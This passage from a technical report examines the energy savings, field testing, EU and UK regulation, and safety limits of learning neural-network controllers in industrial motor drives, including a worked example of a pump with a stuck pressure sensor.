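| Electricity used by industrial motor systems | 7,740 TWh | 7,740 TWh |
| Share that passes through a drive | 25% | 25% |
| **Flux:** share of this used at light load | 20% | 40% |
| Saving at light load | 1% | 2.4% |
| Share of that saving which existing energy optimisers miss | 25% | 75% |
| *Saved by adjusting flux* | *1 TWh* | *14 TWh* |
| **Speed:** share used by pumps and fans that could run slower | 10% | 30% |
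| Possible reduction in speed | 1% | 5% |
| Resulting saving, by the cube law | 3% | 14% |
| *Saved by choosing a lower speed* | *6 TWh* | *83 TWh* |
| **Total** | **7 TWh** | **97 TWh** |

The possible saving ranges from 0.03% to 0.4% of the world's electricity. Even the low end, 7 TWh a year, would be worth £700 million at 10p per kilowatt-hour, which is more than a small company needs for a business. The high end is about a fifth of the 485 TWh that data centres used in 2025, according to the IEA. But if only one drive in twenty gets the new controller, the saving falls to between 0.3 and 5 TWh. Replacing the worst tenth of the world's motors would save around 30 TWh, according to Controls, Drives & Automation.

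Most of the high estimate comes from choosing a lower speed, which depends on sensors and permissions outside the drive. On these assumptions, a network that adjusts only the flux would save at most 14 TWh, or less than 0.1% of the world's electricity.

Pumps and fans in buildings would add to the total, but even if they doubled the electricity passing through drives, the high estimate would stay below 1% of world consumption. Making drives easier to set up could also save electricity if more buyers adopted them. Each 1% of the remaining industrial motor electricity that moved to drives for this reason would save about 15 TWh, assuming ABB's typical saving of 25%. This indirect benefit could be as large as the whole saving from flux control, though nobody has shown that set-up is what holds buyers back.

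These amounts are a small part of the 20 to 30% saving that 4E EMSA considers possible, which would be 2,700 to 4,000 TWh a year. Most of that would come from better valves, pipes, pumps and motors, and from adding drives to motors that lack them.

### What a fair test would measure

A field test should measure electricity where it enters the drive, so that the result includes losses in the drive and the electricity used by any extra computer the controller needs. It should also measure the work done, which for a pump means measuring flow and pressure and reporting kilowatt-hours per cubic metre at the required pressure. Otherwise a controller could appear efficient because it delivered less water.

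The comparison matters as much as the meter. Four arrangements on the same machine would separate the savings:

1. the existing drive with its automatic tuning and energy optimiser switched on, at the owner's usual settings
2. the same drive after an engineer has chosen the best speed or pressure schedule
3. the neural network adjusting the flux, with speed and pressure kept as in the second arrangement
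4. the neural network choosing the speed or pressure as well

Comparing the first and second arrangements shows how much an owner could save without new technology. The third shows the effect of the flux alone, and the fourth shows whether the network finds better operating points than the engineer did. Repeating the fourth with the network's weights frozen would show whether continued learning helps.

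The operators should switch between arrangements in random order, for example every day, because the weather, the water level and demand all change. Using one meter throughout removes most of its calibration error from the comparison. The length of the test depends on the size of the saving. If energy per cubic metre normally varies by 3% from day to day, and the days are independent, a standard calculation gives the number of days needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

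days per arrangement ≈ 16 × (daily variation / saving)²

| Saving to detect | Days per arrangement |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2 |
| 2.4% | 25 |
| 1% | 144 |

A large saving from a better pressure setting would therefore show up quickly, although the test should still run through different seasons to show whether the saving lasts. Savings from flux are easier to measure on a test bench, where a second motor can hold the load at a quarter, half and full. Testers can also restore full load suddenly while the flux is low, and record how far the speed dips and whether the motor stalls.

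Whoever runs the test should publish how many hours the motor spends at each load, because adjusting the motor's magnetic flux saves less electricity as the load rises.

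## Safety rules and tests for controllers that learn in service

A learning controller that saves electricity must also be safe enough to sell, but nobody can inspect its final settings before delivery because it learns them in service. Drive makers already keep software they cannot fully trust separate from the functions that protect people.

### Safety functions in today's drives

An ordinary drive can limit a motor's speed or hold it still, but most manufacturers have not developed the software for this to a functional safety standard. GAMBICA, a British trade association whose members include drive makers, therefore advises machine builders not to rely on this software to protect people (*Variable Speed Drives And the Functional Safety Of Machinery*, 2019). It recommends a separate system that monitors, for example, the speed or a switch on a guard, and cuts the power when a reading crosses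 a limit.

Some drives have certified safety functions built in. The most basic is safe torque off, which blocks the pulses that operate the drive's electronic switches. A motor turns only when these switches conduct in different pairs, one after another, so it produces no torque even if one switch fails and conducts by itself. Safe torque off does not disconnect the wiring or brake the motor, so a heavy fan coasts to a stop and the load on a hoist can fall unless a brake holds it.

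IEC 61800-5-2 is the standard for these functions. The IEC (2016), the international body for electrical standards, treats a drive's safety functions as one part of a larger safety system. The standard grades them by how rarely they fail dangerously. A dangerous failure must occur less than once in a million hours of operation at safety integrity level 2, and less than once in ten million at level 3. *The Safe torque off function*, a chapter of an ABB drive manual, lists IEC 61800-5-2 among the standards that safe torque off meets.

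This separation lets a drive maker change the speed controller without redesigning the safety function. A learning network could likewise serve as the speed controller without being certified. But GAMBICA also calls for reviewing the machine's risk assessment after any change to its control system. That would include a software update that adds a learning network to a drive already in service.

### What the Machinery Regulation covers

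The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. It excludes electric motors and low-voltage control gear that fall under the EU's electrical safety rules. An ordinary drive sold separately normally counts as control gear. A manufacturer that combines a drive, a motor and a pump for a particular use has made machinery and is responsible for the safety of the control system.

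The strictest procedure covers parts with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". A safety function protects against a risk, and its failure could increase that risk. For these parts, the manufacturer must use a notified body, an outside organisation that a government has authorised to assess products. The Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission, confirmed this requirement. The European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026) limit the assessment to the embedded learning system rather than the whole machine.

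An ordinary speed controller is therefore outside this procedure, even if it learns. What matters is the network's job:

| What the network does | Does the network require a notified body? |
|---|---|
| Adjusts gains, flux or target speed, while separate devices protect people | No |
| Keeps learning, and limits the speed to protect people when a guard is open | Yes |
| Does the same protective job with weights frozen before sale | Uncertain |

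The last row is uncertain because the law does not define "self-evolving", as the testing company Intertek (2025) pointed out. The preamble exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. A plastic network is self-evolving under any interpretation, but a frozen network is hard to classify because it can no longer learn, yet nobody programmed its behaviour in the usual sense.

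A learning speed controller must still meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements for control systems. Neither errors in its logic nor settings it changes while learning may create a hazard. A self-evolving system designed to work with some autonomy must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include hazards that could foreseeably arise as the system's behaviour evolves.

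Software-based safety systems must also be able to record data on their safety decisions and keep it for a year. Records of interventions and new versions of safety software must be kept for five years. A network that only saves energy does not need the one-year record.

A machine legally becomes a new product only after a change that the manufacturer did not foresee, that raises the risk, and that requires new protective measures. Planned learning therefore does not make it a new product. A factory that removed the limits on a network's output could meet these conditions and would then have to assess the machine again.

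The Commission's guide to these rules is incomplete. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the expert group endorsed a chapter on cybersecurity and control systems on 5 November 2026, but the editors had not agreed on the text about AI safety functions. The published chapter explains the requirements on outside interference and software records but not the limits on what a machine may change while learning. Manufacturers will have to interpret those limits themselves if the rest of the guide does not appear before January.

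### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act sets its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems. An AI component of a machine is high-risk if it is a safety component and the machine must undergo an outside assessment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July, made two relevant changes.

The first change is that AI used solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Because of that exception, separate protection has legal as well as engineering value. If a certified device stops the motor whenever the network drives it too fast, the manufacturer can argue that a failure of the network alone would not endanger anyone.

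The second change moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed this because manufacturers will no longer need two assessments. The industry association says this will save a typical small or medium-sized company up to €600,000 in the first year. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that AI now performs safety-critical jobs that mechanical safeguards or people once did, so its failure can kill. The dispute concerns networks with a safety function and makes little difference to a network that only adjusts a fan's speed and has separate protection.

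### Cybersecurity and British law

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with software that can connect to another device or a network. A drive with a data port counts, even if its neural network learns without the cloud. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product. From 11 December 2027, they must also sell products with secure default settings, document the software components, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years.

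Learning complicates those updates, because a security patch that changes how the network reads its inputs could make the learned weights unsuitable. Erasing those weights would make the controller learn again from the start. The drive maker also has to protect the sensor readings, since an attacker could feed the drive false ones and let the network learn the wrong behaviour without altering any of the software.

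Great Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, and its law on connected products covers consumer devices. The Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which put the EU's previous machinery directive into British law, forbid uncontrolled changes in a machine's parameters that could create a hazard, though they do not mention self-evolving behaviour. Once a machine is in service, separate regulations from 1998 make its user responsible for keeping it safe.

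Northern Ireland follows the EU's machinery rules. Its Department for the Economy (2026) concluded that the July amendment changes how authorities will assess machinery containing AI, but does not immediately create new duties for all machinery. A British company such as Luffy AI also has to meet the EU rules if its customers sell machines in the EU.

### Limits around the network

The most useful limit is on what the network can do to the rest of the drive. Take the conveyor from the earlier examples, whose inertia J varies between 0.01 and 0.05 kg m². The network outputs one number, m, and the drive multiplies both speed-loop gains, 0.5 and 6.25, by it. The damping ratio is then

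ζ = 0.1 × √(m / J)

An m of 1 suits the light machine and 5 suits the heavy one, so the drive accepts only values from 1 to 5. If m is too low for the heavy machine, the speed overshoots, as before. If m is too high for the light machine, delays can cause growing oscillations. With a total delay of 3 milliseconds, this would start when m reached about 10, twice the upper limit.

An engineer can check this range before sale without examining any weights. The check assumes the inertia stays within its range. If a coupling snaps while m is 5, the motor may be left turning only its own rotor. With an inertia of 0.005, the loop would be almost unstable, so the drive should treat a sudden loss of load as a fault.

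The check also covers only fixed values of m. A loop that is stable at every fixed setting can become unstable if the setting changes quickly, so the drive must also limit how fast m changes. At one unit per second, m takes four seconds to go from 1 to 5, which is 100 times the loop's time constant of 0.04 seconds.

Limits on the weights don't constrain the network's overall gain tightly enough to give the same protection, but they are useful as an alarm. If a weight leaves the range seen in training, the network is probably operating in conditions that its designers did not simulate.

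When a check fails, a conventional controller can take over. Until then, it should run in the background and match its output to the network's, or the motor will jerk at the changeover. Once it takes over, it should stay in control until a person clears the fault, because switching back and forth between the controllers can itself cause oscillation.

In a frozen mode, the network keeps running but its weights stop changing. An owner could use it during an acceptance test, or permanently on a fan whose conditions hardly vary. The drive maker has to test this mode separately, because some of the simulated robots studied by Dittrich and colleagues could not move when their weight updates were paused.

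Logs let an engineer find out afterwards what the network had learned. A network with 85 connections, each with a 2-byte weight, needs 170 bytes to store one copy of its weights. Saving a copy every 2 milliseconds would produce 7.3 gigabytes a day. Saving one every hour would produce 1.5 megabytes a year, and a rolling record of the last ten seconds, with a copy every 2 milliseconds, would take another 0.85 megabytes.

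### A pump with a stuck sensor

In a hypothetical system, a pump keeps a closed water circuit at 4 bar by running at 80% speed. A network sets the target speed between 50% and 90%, and can change it by one percentage point a second. While the network is adapting to a newly cleaned filter, the pressure sensor sticks at 3.8 bar.

1. The network raises the speed, but the reading does not change. A conventional pressure controller would also speed up, because its integral term would keep growing. The network, however, also learns from the false reading, as if the pump had become weaker.
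2. The drive compares the reading with the pressure that the speed should produce, 4 × (speed / 80)². After three seconds the speed is 83%, the expected pressure is 4.3 bar, and the gap passes the alarm threshold of 0.5 bar. One second later the gap is still there, and the drive registers a fault.
3. The drive stops the learning, restores the weights it saved before the fault, and returns the pump to a fixed 80%.
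4. If the drive misses the fault, the speed stops rising at 90%, where the real pressure is 5.1 bar. At full speed it would reach 6.25.
5. If that limit fails too, a separate pressure switch triggers safe torque off at 5.5 bar.

The fallback in step 3 must not use the broken sensor, because a conventional pressure controller that relied on it would take over smoothly and then make the same mistake. Restoring the weights matters because learning can be fast. At 100 updates a second, the network makes 400 updates before the drive reacts, while Najarro and Risi's robots needed at most 80 to acquire a whole new set of weights.

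A burst pipe also makes the pressure lower than the speed would suggest, and keeping the pump at 80% would then flood the building. A burst lets more water through and usually makes the pump draw more power, so measuring the motor's power helps distinguish the two faults. Stopping the motor isn't always safe either. If the pump cools a furnace, losing the flow may be worse than excess pressure, so the designer has to choose the safe response for each installation.

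A sensor that drifts slowly is harder to detect. If its reading falls by 0.1 bar a month, the gap takes five months to reach the threshold. By then the real pressure is 4.5 bar and the pump is using about 19% more power than it should. A conventional controller would waste the same electricity, but a learning one could also adapt its weights to the error.

In this design the pressure switch performs the safety function. If the manufacturer left out the switch and relied on the network to keep the pressure safe, the network would perform that function and a notified body would have to assess it.

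### ISO and IEC guidance

In 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report with guidance on AI and functional safety. The report classifies an AI system by its use and by how well engineers can verify it. The lowest level of use is for AI that has no safety function and cannot affect one, because the designer has separated the two. The pump's network belongs there if it cannot disable the pressure switch. The next level is for AI that can affect a safety function indirectly, for example by wearing out a brake through constant oscillation.

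For verification, AI falls into three classes: AI that existing safety standards can handle, AI that needs additional methods, and AI for which no adequate methods are known. A plastic network with a safety function would be hard to place in the first class, because its weights after a year in service will differ from those the assessor examined.

The report gives advice but sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot certify a product against it. ISO and IEC began work on a follow-up specification with requirements, TS 22440. IEC 61508 is the general standard on which IEC 61800-5-2 is based. For safety integrity level 2 and above, its 2010 edition recommends against using AI to correct faults and against software that reconfigures itself while running.

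### Testing or proof

A drive maker could reasonably argue that tests are enough for a learning controller that is kept within limits. Manufacturers do not prove that today's speed loops will be stable on every customer's machine. An engineer sets the gains and tests them, and safe torque off handles the worst failures. A proof also applies only to machines that meet its assumptions, as the Rohrs result showed, while a test on a real pump includes whatever the proof left out.

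The main reason to demand a proof is that a test may not last long enough to reveal a fault. The X-15's adaptive autopilot had flown dozens of times before the fatal flight, and slow drift can stay hidden for longer than any acceptance test. If a manufacturer wants 95% confidence that its controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, it has to run the controller for about 3 million hours without a failure. A thousand pumps could complete that test in 125 days, but the calculation assumes that a failure is no more likely in the third year than in the first month. If drift takes two years to cause trouble, all thousand pumps will pass.

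Learning also makes identical drives behave differently from one another. As each controller adapts to its machine, it no longer exactly matches the one that passed the test.

These objections are strong when a network controls the motor's torque directly, but much weaker when it only adjusts a conventional loop, because the proof then doesn't have to cover the network. For the conveyor, an engineer needs to prove that the speed loop stays stable for every m from 1 to 5 and every inertia in the range, as long as m changes slowly. The result holds whatever the network learns, provided that the software enforcing the limits works, and that software can be short enough to check thoroughly.

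Tests are still needed to find out how well the controller performs and whether the fallback works. They should include stuck sensors, broken couplings, and months of steady running followed by a sudden change of load, when drift would show. The Machinery Regulation does not prescribe either method for a network without a safety function. A customer may want more evidence than the law requires, because a conveyor that oscillates behind its guards can ruin a day's production without endangering anyone.
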